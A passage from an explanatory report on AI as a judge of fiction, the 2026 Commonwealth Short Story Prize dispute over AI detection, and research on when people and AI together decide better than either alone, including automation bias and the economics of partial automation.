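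The groups also disagreed with each other. When the AI had only instructions and examples, trained readers strongly preferred the human writing and general readers leaned towards the AI's. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) attributes such conflicts to differences in what experts and ordinary readers value. If that is right, adding more people to a jury will not bring it closer to an objectively correct winner. The organiser's choice of judges partly determines what kind of story wins.

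### How closely AI agrees with readers

Early language models were poor judges of fiction. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a test in which the ratings of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had almost no correlation with those of experts. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves. The survey also reports that AI ratings are good for comparing the overall quality of story-writing systems but much weaker for judging individual stories, which is what a prize requires.

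Newer models do better on some tasks. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated 200 retold stories on qualities such as completeness. Its ratings correlated with the middle rating of three people at 0.44 on average. A typical person's correlation with the other two was 0.40, so the model predicted the group's opinion about as well as another person would have. But checking whether a retold story is complete is easier than recognising an original one.

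AI judges also have tastes that readers do not share. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an AI judge almost always chose stories by models that reason before answering over stories by models that do not, while people chose the reasoning models' stories only 55% of the time. The AI judge also gave much higher marks for engagement to stories with short sentences. But the readers hardly agreed with one another, so their judgments are not a firm standard for correcting the AI.

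A more awkward problem for a prize that bans AI writing is that an AI sifter may favour the entries that break the ban. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of stories without telling either kind of judge who had written them. People rated the human and AI stories about equally on most measures, but the AI judges systematically favoured the AI stories. Suppose AI wrote 5% of a prize's entries, and an AI sifter is three times as likely to longlist them as other entries. They would take about 27 of the 200 places instead of 10.

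### Can a jury write down what it wants?

Organisers might hope to improve an AI judge by giving it clear criteria. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can help, using real decisions that included readers' votes on stories in an online writing forum. One model scored stories on criteria that an AI had put into words, such as whether the rhythm holds when read aloud. Another model also learned directly from the stories and votes.

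Given one popular and one less popular story, the model with written criteria ranked the popular one higher 66.5% of the time, and the other model did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The share of predictable taste that the criteria captured was therefore

*(66.5 − 50) / (79.2 − 50) = 57%*

The rest may be a preference that readers share but cannot easily put into words. Spangher and colleagues tried more criteria, better instructions and stronger judges, but none of these closed the gap.

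Surprisingly, a written rubric predicted which stories experts would list as the best just as well as a model that learned from examples. But across the fields in the study, expert selections were often the hardest to predict by any method, so this result doesn't show that a rubric could replace the experts. A prize's organizers could probably describe much of what its past winners have in common, but they would still struggle to predict the next one.

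A model trained on past winners would also tend to favour similar stories. Kejera notes that only one science-fiction story has ever won a regional Commonwealth prize. A human judge who thinks the genre is overdue for another win can take that into account when choosing.

### A second chance for rejected stories

No well-known literary prize appears to let software choose its shortlist, and the Commonwealth Foundation promises entrants to its short story prize that people read their work at every stage. An AI could read all 7,806 entries quickly without getting bored, but it would judge them all by the same taste.

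Suppose an unusual story would appeal to one reader in five. If its author enters it for five prizes and a different person sifts the entries at each, the chance that at least one of them passes it on is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five prizes use the same AI and it scores the story poorly, the chance is close to zero. Robodebt carried the same danger because it relied on a single rule.

A safer use of AI would be to give rejected stories a second chance. People would still read everything once. The AI would then pick 200 of the stories they had rejected, and somebody would read those again. The second reading would take about 47 hours and could not eliminate anyone. To test the AI, organisers could mix its picks with 200 rejected stories chosen at random, without telling the readers which were which. If the AI's picks did no better than the random ones, the prize could stop using it.

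Writers would have to agree to this. The foundation objects to giving unpublished stories to AI checkers because of concerns about consent and ownership. A prize could ask for permission on the entry form and run the software on its own computers.

### The dispute over the 2026 winner

In May 2026 the foundation announced its regional winners, and the British literary magazine *Granta* published them online. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago, about a poor farmer who plots to murder his wife. On 18 May people on social media said the story read like AI writing, citing its many "not this, but that" sentences. One of them ran it through the AI detector Pangram, which classed it as 100% AI-generated.

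Pangram, the company that makes the detector, then tested every regional winner since 2012. Its *ai is writing prize winning fiction* reports that the detector flagged three of the five winners from 2026 and one from 2025.

According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code*, Nazir said the story was his own and that detectors wrongly flag polished human prose. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that he later said he had gone through six or seven drafts and often dictated to his phone, refining a few lines at a time.

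*Granta* had no part in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), disclosed that the magazine had asked the chatbot Claude whether the story was AI-generated. Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but added that a few passages did not fit the pattern and might be a core written by a human. Rausing wrote that the truth might never be known, and that AI-generated criticism of the writers could be biased. The magazine kept the stories online while the foundation investigated.

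The foundation at first defended its reliance on trust. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, said that detectors could be wrong and that every shortlisted writer had stated that they used no AI. As criticism grew, the foundation spent a month reviewing the winning stories. It interviewed the regional winners, examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. It did not use a detector. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied the winners had not used AI to write the stories.

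*Granta* changed its editorial policy and ended its arrangement to publish the winners. Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). The foundation has since postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January while it reviews its rules.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

The dispute mixed a question of fact, whether AI wrote the story, with a question of judgement, whether the story deserved to win. The first is hard to check, but it has a factual answer. On the second, the Caribbean judge called Nazir's language "sublime", while the novelist Marlon James mocked the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink." Neither a detector nor a folder of drafts can settle that disagreement.

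The case for using Pangram, an AI detector, to judge whether AI wrote a story is stronger than its critics admit. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* cites a study by University of Chicago economists which found that Pangram wrongly flags 0.5% or less of human-written text. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of it wrongly flagging at least three of five human-written stories would be about one in 800,000.

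But the mistakes may not be independent. The same judges chose all five stories, and they may like a style that the detector confuses with AI. Kejera also points to research that found detectors biased against people who do not write standard English. The Argument reports that Pangram flagged no winner from before 2025, which counts against both explanations, though literary fashions change. The foundation saw how the stories had developed, so it has more direct evidence about these writers than a detector, which analyses only the finished text.

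The foundation's evidence has limits too. Someone could generate text with AI and then fake the drafts, so a review has to check whether the changes make sense and whether the author can explain them. The foundation was also reviewing its own prize and did not publish the drafts, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion. Pangram also has an interest, because it sells detection. Claude's opinion is the weakest of the three, since nobody had measured how often it is wrong about stories like this one.

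Automatically disqualifying every entrant flagged by a detector would be risky even if the detector were accurate. If 5% of the 7,806 entrants used AI, a detector that catches 90% of AI-written stories and wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written ones would correctly flag about 351 entrants and wrongly flag about 37. If only 1% used AI, it would correctly flag about 70 and wrongly flag about 39, so more than a third of the flagged entrants would be honest. James O'Sullivan, a scholar quoted by Global Voices, warns that a screenshot from a detector should not be enough to publicly brand somebody a fraud.

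Organisers could avoid that by using the detector only on the shortlist, and only to decide whose drafts to examine. With 25 stories on the shortlist, there would be about one false alarm every eight years on average. Asking all 25 writers for their drafts before announcing the result would be fairer, because nobody would be under suspicion.

The foundation had the authority to decide who won and relied on people and documents to do so, but it could not make *Granta* endorse the result. Although the winner stayed the same, the prize lost the magazine, which had published its winners for more than a decade, and with it some of the prestige it could offer.

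### What other prizes allow

The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation in October 2026. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classed as AI-generated almost all of the winning story, by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. Kundizeza denied the allegation and said the story drew on his own life (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

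The prize interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and hired an independent digital forensic investigator. Four Word drafts represented up to 27 hours of work. The Caine Prize's *Press* reports that the review found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stands. Using an outside investigator partly answers the objection that a prize is judging itself. From 2027, publishers must submit a declaration about AI with every story, and shortlisted writers must make one too. Judges will get guidance on raising concerns, and the prize will publish its procedure for reviewing them.

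An organiser can also give software a larger role in deciding the result. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that in 2024 a poetry competition for migrant workers in Singapore withdrew all eight winners after concluding that AI had generated three of the poems. Its review relied partly on two AI detectors.

Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award avoids most of this by allowing AI. Yu reports that 491 of the 2,107 entries in its latest round were partly created by AI, and that three of the four winners in the general category had used AI. One apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another extensively rewrote material from ChatGPT. In October 2026 a new French award, the Prix Pascal, invited books written in collaboration with AI, according to Euronews' *Prix Pascal* (2026).

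These rules all cover who may write the entries, and not who judges them. A prize could accept AI-written stories and still have only people choose the winner. Accepting them would spare the judges from guessing who wrote what, but it would also change what they are honouring. A writer who rejected a hundred AI drafts and polished the best one has shown good taste, which is a different achievement from writing the story.

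### Would people value an AI jury's choice?

Experiments suggest that people value the same text less when they think AI wrote it. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin showed people passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and AI-written versions of them, sometimes with the human and AI labels swapped. People judged a passage more favourably when the label said a human had written it. AI models showed the same bias more strongly.

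An AI judge may be unreliable whether or not it knows who wrote an entry. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* reports that AI judges favoured AI writing when the texts were unlabelled. Haverals and Martin found that labels identifying the author as human or AI pushed AI judges towards human writing. Anonymous judging protects entrants from a human judge's prejudices, but it would not be enough to make an AI judge fair.

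Human judges can also reward AI writing when they do not know that an AI wrote it. Yu describes a Chinese science-fiction contest in 2023 whose organiser hid an AI-generated story among the entries. The story won a second prize, but so did 17 others, and nearly half of the entries won a prize.

All of these tests concern the author. To learn whether people also discount an AI judge, researchers could show participants the same winning story and tell half of them that a jury of novelists chose it and half that an AI did. They could then ask participants how much they would pay for the author's next book and how impressive they found the award. The two answers might differ. Someone who wants an enjoyable book may be happy with a recommendation from software, because they will soon know whether they like it. An award is more like a credence good, and its worth depends on who gave it.

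A prize could also keep its standing if its judges quietly had a good deal of help from AI, as long as they read the finalists and could explain their choice. That would be harder if they only approved a ranking. In the Commonwealth dispute, the chair of the judges, the novelist Louise Doughty, publicly defended the winning story as original and deeply moving, which put her own reputation at risk. Software has no reputation to risk, though the organisation that uses it does.

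AI recommendations may depend on human juries more than the reverse. English found that of the twelve qualities Netflix prioritised in its subscribers' taste profiles, six came from critics, festivals and awards, "Oscar Winners" being one example. If juries began to follow an AI that had learned from earlier juries, a new award would look like a fresh opinion but would partly copy old ones. Readers who gave it full weight would count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

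## When a person and a machine together decide better than either alone

Many decisions, unlike a literary jury's choice, have a right answer, so researchers can test whether a person and a machine together decide better than either alone, which is called complementarity. This is harder than beating the person alone, because a pair can do that and still do worse than the machine alone.

### What 106 experiments found

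*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well the person, the machine and the pair performed, and together the experiments gave 370 comparisons. Because they used different measures of success, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the spread of the results. On this scale, called Hedges' *g*, 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

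| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, when creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the machine was better alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between creating content and making decisions is too large for chance to explain easily. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to share, because a person can supply the idea and the machine can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each worked out a complete answer, and the person then made the final decision.

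Whether a person and a machine together did better than either alone depended most on which of them was better alone. In one study, people did two tasks with the help of an AI that was 73% accurate at both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. The figures fit this explanation. Suppose the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent, and the pair is right when both are right and wrong when both are wrong. Exactly one of them would then be right on about 48% of the reviews and 36% of the bird pictures. To reach the pair's scores, people would have had to choose the right answer for 60%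 of those reviews and 86% of those pictures. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right on 69% of those reviews.

Part of the reversal is arithmetic, though. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and only 9 on the birds, but the pair had a much smaller gap to close on the birds.

### Whether newer AI changes the result

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that these experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI, and that the average loss disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That could have been a sign that pairs were improving.

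Later evidence does not support this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, in which people did better on average with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers). The agents may have misread some papers, since the checks covered only about 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind current ones.

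More than nine in ten of these comparisons therefore cannot show whether the person was still needed. An organisation that measures only how much AI helps its staff cannot tell this either.

Trials with doctors have found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

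### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is one reason people and machines together do less well than hoped. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a woman for more tests because of a false mark. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a tumour the software left unmarked.

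In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers looked at whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that line. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so the advice did slightly more harm than good.

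The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7%, because experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 cases. But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among experts who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

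Automation bias depends partly on how much effort it takes to disagree with the machine. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Stakes and expertise may matter too. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Several of the studies that did find it used online workers, who are paid to work quickly and had no stake in the answers.

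### Rejecting good advice

People also override machines when they should not, as most of the bail judges and many of the hiring managers did. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines why. The researchers recruited ordinary Americans online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, earned a bonus for each correct answer, and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 80% of statements rated at 80% were true.

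When the AI was confident, participants would have done better by copying it. They didn't copy it mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight even though they were not overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If so, training should show amateurs a record of their own mistakes and show professionals the machine's results.

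### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who knows exactly how reliable the machine is can still misuse its advice by counting shared evidence twice, as the radiologists did. Suppose an estate agent is valuing a house on a street where the typical price is $300,000. The agent's two clues are the state of the kitchen, which suggests $300,000, and a recent sale next door, which suggests $360,000. A valuation program's two clues are the same sale and local rents, and the rents suggest $300,000. All three clues are equally reliable, and the typical price deserves as much weight as two of them.

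Without the program, the agent would estimate $315,000. The agent's clues average $330,000, and so do the program's. An agent who treats these as independent opinions gives each the weight of two clues and arrives at

*(2 × 300 + 2 × 330 + 2 × 330) / 6 = 320*

in thousands of dollars. Counting every clue once gives

*(2 × 300 + 300 + 360 + 300) / 5 = 312*

The program's only new information should have lowered the agent's estimate. Instead, counting the sale next door twice raised it.

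Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turned this mistake, known as correlation neglect, into a general model. They measure how good a source of information is by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let *P* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *H* that of the person's own evidence and *M* that of the machine's. Let *s* be the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The average squared errors are then

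*person alone: 1 / (P + H)*

*machine alone: 1 / (P + M)*

*person with machine: 1 / T + 2sM / T², where T = P + H + M*

The term with *s* is the loss from overlap. It is zero if all the machine's evidence is new, and otherwise it reflects both the lack of new information and the double counting. The table shows some results when *P* and *H* are both 1.

| Machine's clues the person already has | Machine's precision | Person alone | Person with machine | Machine alone |
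|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.500 | **0.444** | 0.500 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.375 | **0.333** |
| 80% | 0.5 | **0.500** | 0.528 | 0.667 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.455** |

The first row covers the estate agent's case, where double counting spoiled one valuation but the program's advice would still help on average. In the third row, the advice does harm even though it contains some new information. This can happen only if the person already has more than half of the machine's clues.

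With some rearranging, the formulas show that the machine alone does better than the person with the machine when

*2sM(P + M) > H(P + H + M)*

If half the clues are shared and *P* and *H* are 1, the machine passes this threshold at a precision of about 1.41. The left side grows faster than the right as *M* increases, so a machine that keeps improving eventually does best alone. With the same *P* and *H*, the pair is never the best choice if more than 75% of the clues are shared. The person should then decide alone until the machine becomes more accurate, and the machine alone after that.

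Separate evidence can help far more. In another of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the two use unrelated evidence, flags from both mean an 83% chance.

All this assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap. Someone who allowed for it correctly would do at least as well with the machine's advice as either would alone. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to recognise shared evidence and training machines to predict what people miss. They leave it to later research to measure how much evidence people and machines share in real jobs, so nobody can yet use the threshold to decide whether, say, a loan officer should see a credit score.

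### Authority and effort

These explanations assume the person already has information, but people have to gather it, and they put in less effort if their findings may not affect the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows that this loss of effort can justify letting a person decide even when the machine would choose better.

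The following figures are invented, but the structure is theirs. A company has to choose a supplier. The best one is worth 1 to the company, and the purchasing manager's favourite is worth 0.9. The manager gets 1 from that favourite and 0.5 from the company's best. The other suppliers are so bad that choosing nobody, which is worth 0, is better than guessing. The machine identifies the best supplier 30% of the time and otherwise finds nothing. The manager's chance of finding out about the suppliers equals the effort *e* he or she puts in, and that effort reduces the manager's payoff by *e*²/2.

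If the machine has the last word, the manager's findings matter only in the 70% of cases where the machine finds nothing, so the manager chooses an effort of 0.70. If the manager has the last word, the findings always matter. The machine's suggestion is still a tolerable fallback, so the manager slacks off a little and chooses 0.85. The company can expect

*manager decides: 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.81*

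*machine decides: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.74*

The company should let the manager decide, even though the machine always picks the better supplier when it picks one. Letting the manager decide is better only because it affects the manager's effort. If that effort were 0.70 either way, letting the manager decide would be worth only 0.72.

A better machine can even make the company worse off. With no machine to fall back on, this manager would investigate fully, and the company would get 0.90. The machine would be worth having only if it found the best supplier at least about 89% of the time. The result is extreme, partly because the company in this example pays nothing for the manager's time.

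Some evidence suggests that good machines make people lazy. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a description of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a lower-quality AI or none. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was most uncertain, but this made their own judgement only modestly worse. People made the final decision in both experiments, so neither tested what happens when an organisation takes that decision away from them.

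### Dividing the cases

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by giving each case to a person or to a machine, instead of having the machine advise people on every case. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two approaches in a second round of their fact-checking experiment. The AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people decided the rest, with or without seeing the AI's probability estimate.

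| Arrangement | Correct | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's advice on every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| Divided, people get no advice | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Divided, people get advice | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than having the AI advise people on all of them, and it took less than half the time. Once the AI had judged the statements it could classify with high confidence, its advice on the rest added almost nothing, because an estimate like "55% likely to be true" is not much help.

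The people in this experiment could search the web and GPT-4o could not, an advantage they might not have today. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, the best arrangement would still give some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Accuracy is therefore no longer a good reason to involve people in this task.

Advice may be more useful where people and machines notice different things about the same case. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, used image-classification experiments to find the best use of limited human time. The best plan was for the AI to classify the easy images alone, advise people on images that both classified about equally well, and leave the hard ones to people without advice. Automating the easy images gives people more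 time for the others. Comparing accuracy on a single image would not show this benefit.

Any such plan needs a cut-off for what counts as easy, and experts have to grade some of the AI's answers to find it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops rules for using these grades to automate as much work as possible while limiting the error rate among unchecked answers.

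### Having the person judge first

When the law or public opinion requires a person to decide every case, the organisation has to improve the machine's advice or how people use it. One simple method is to have people commit to an answer before the machine shows them its answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, presumably because people have to think about the case for themselves.

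Judging first does not remove the problem. The experts who estimated tumour cells did so, but wrong advice still led them to abandon 38 correct answers. In the 2026 trial with doctors, neither order produced a clear advantage over the AI alone. Judging first also does not stop people from counting shared evidence twice. The estate agent had a firm valuation before seeing the program's, which then seemed to confirm it.

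A program could instead combine the person's and the AI's judgements, using past cases to work out how much weight to give each. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this would have been right 75.3% of the time in their experiment, hardly better than dividing the statements between people and the AI. Their estimate used judgements people made after seeing the AI's probability, so judgements made without seeing it might add more. But people would still have to assess every statement, which would lose the time saved by dividing them.

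### Showing the machine's confidence

In the older experiments, showing people the machine's confidence made no significant difference on average, possibly because many machines' confidence is uninformative. If a machine is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer, its confidence is accurate overall but doesn't help people decide which answers to reject.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared several AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure of this is the chance that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. When that chance was 10 percentage points higher, the advantage of the person and AI together over the better of the two alone was about 2 points greater. An organisation choosing an AI adviser should therefore ask about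 this measure as well as accuracy.

The display can be simple. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw only one of three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", did as well as those who saw exact probabilities (72.5% and 72.3%).

### Letting people learn from the results

People can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out whether they or the machine was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that researchers told participants the right answers as they went along in only 10 of them. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

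Explanations of the machine's reasoning were associated with clear losses when participants were not told the right answers (*g* = −0.31), and with a possible gain when they were (*g* = 0.30, but with a range that includes zero). This makes sense, because a plausible explanation is persuasive whether or not the machine is right, and people can tell which explanations to believe only by seeing the outcome. But no experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

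Feedback alone is not enough either. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and still trusted themselves too much. They judged only 30 or 40 statements each, and a professional who handles thousands of cases might learn more, but only if they find out reasonably soon whether they were right. A fraud investigator may find out within days, but an employer rarely learns whether it was right to reject an applicant.

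## How the boundary moves as machine-aided decisions spread

The best division of work between people and machines soon changes, because machines get cheaper and more accurate and people get used to them. As machines spread, they also change how many decisions there are to make and how good people are at making them.

### Why a firm might automate only part of a task

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a firm can buy as accurate an AI system as it likes, but each improvement costs more than the last. The firm's bill for a task is

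*total cost = W × (1 − v × r) + K*

where *W* is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, *v* is the share of the work that AI could do in principle, *r* is the share of that work the AI saves, and *K* is the cost of the AI. A more accurate system raises both *r* and *K*.

The model measures saved labour by how much uncertainty the AI removes. For example, a worker sorting parcels into eight equally common categories needs three yes-or-no questions per parcel. If an AI narrows the choice to two categories, only one question remains, so the AI saves two-thirds of the work.

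The amount of training needed rises steeply because extra training helps less and less. For a simple two-way choice, Li and colleagues' estimates imply that halving the part of the error that more training can remove takes about 5.7 times as much training. Halving it again takes 32 times the original amount. Harder tasks need more data, more training and larger models. In one comparison, a system with four times the data, five times the training and a model 20 times the size raised the share of labour saved from 80% to 91% when there were two categories, and from 35% to 75% when there were 500.

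The next table uses invented figures for a firm that pays people $100,000 to do a visual task. The figures leave out the cost of running the system.

| Share of labour saved | Cost of building the system | Total cost if one firm pays | Cost per firm if 10 share | Cost per firm if 100 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $60,000 | $51,000 | $50,100 |
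| 80% | $25,000 | **$45,000** | $22,500 | $20,250 |
| 95% | $60,000 | $65,000 | **$11,000** | $5,600 |
| 100% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 | **$1,500** |

A firm on its own should automate 80% of the task and stop there, because the next step costs $35,000 and saves only $15,000 of labour. Ten firms that share a system should automate 95%, and a hundred should automate the whole task. A small firm that spends $10,000 on the task should not build a system.

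### Whether partial automation will last

Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, software that interprets images. They took 420 visual tasks from a US government database and asked 3,778 people who knew the jobs how often workers make mistakes. The software had to match that error rate. They estimated the cost by training an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups.

If every firm builds its own systems, the cheapest arrangement automates about 11% of this visual work, measured by pay (8.4% partially and 2.4% fully). More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. If the whole economy shared one system for each task, 99.6% of the work would be automated, nearly all of it fully. Even then, the software would replace less than 4% of all US labour, because most work isn't visual.

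How much visual work software can take over also depends on how many things workers have to tell apart. When firms in the same industry share systems, software can take over nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, who look for a handful of things. It would take over less than half the visual work of zoologists, who may have to tell more than 250 species apart.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be permanent, but their figures support this only when firms build systems separately. With one shared system per task, partial automation shrinks to 3.8% of the visual work. They treat that case as an upper limit and note that most services built for particular industries do not exist yet. But companies already rent the same general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which spreads the development cost over many customers.

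The models in the study were also tiny. The largest had 88 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" of reasonably complex tasks. A firm that rents a leading model in 2026 starts much further along the curve, and someone else has paid to get it there. The curve still steepens, but on many tasks the model may be good enough before that matters. For example, researchers in the fact-checking experiment in the previous section estimated that people would add almost nothing to the accuracy of a leading model from mid-2026.

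The model may also overstate how much time partial automation saves. In the model, an AI that removes two-thirds of the uncertainty saves two-thirds of the time, but in the chest X-ray experiment, showing radiologists the AI's prediction saved them no time. Someone who has to check whether the AI ruled out the right categories may need to look at everything again. Partial automation saves more time when the machine handles some cases entirely.

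People might keep part of the work for other reasons. De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer, in *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, argue that automation pays off sooner but that employees' reactions will favour companies that use AI to assist staff. This is a forecast, and competitors that automate may overtake those companies before the advantage appears. Law and public opinion are probably stronger obstacles to automation. A lender can't automate a decision that the law reserves for a person, however cheap the software becomes.

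### What people want to hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 uses of AI in nine areas of life, and each person rated one use from each area. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37, creative work 1.93, and mental health and emotional support 1.51. Only 15% of answers were "the entire amount", and 16% were "none".

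Averages can hide disagreement. In personal finance, 17% of answers were to hand everything over to a machine and 19% were to hand over nothing. Any single arrangement a bank offered would therefore annoy many of its customers.

The participants had all used AI before, and 62% had a positive view of it, so the general public would probably hand over less to AI. Wheeler and colleagues stress that people want AI to do much of the work under human control. Some participants said this, including one who wanted to approve each appointment before the AI confirmed it. But only 9% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say, though many more participants may have taken human control for granted.

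People are similarly divided at work. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks from their own jobs. On average, workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, the figure was 17%.

Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts judge how much human involvement each task needed. Workers put the figure higher than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, lower for about 26%, and the same for the rest. Shao and colleagues treat the workers' answers as preferences, but the question asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who gave a high figure in early 2025 may have underestimated AI rather than wanted more human involvement.

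Friis and Riley's survey, described in the first section, separated the two reasons better. For many occupations, people did not want automation even if AI were better and cheaper, but they found it morally repugnant in only 12% of occupations, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). On a seven-point scale of repugnance, automating clergy scored 5.91, administrative law judges and hearing officers 5.62, and file clerks 2.17 (*Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, 2026).

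The three surveys used different questions and samples, so their percentages are not comparable. But all three found resistance to automating creative work, and the two that covered emotional support also found resistance to automating that.

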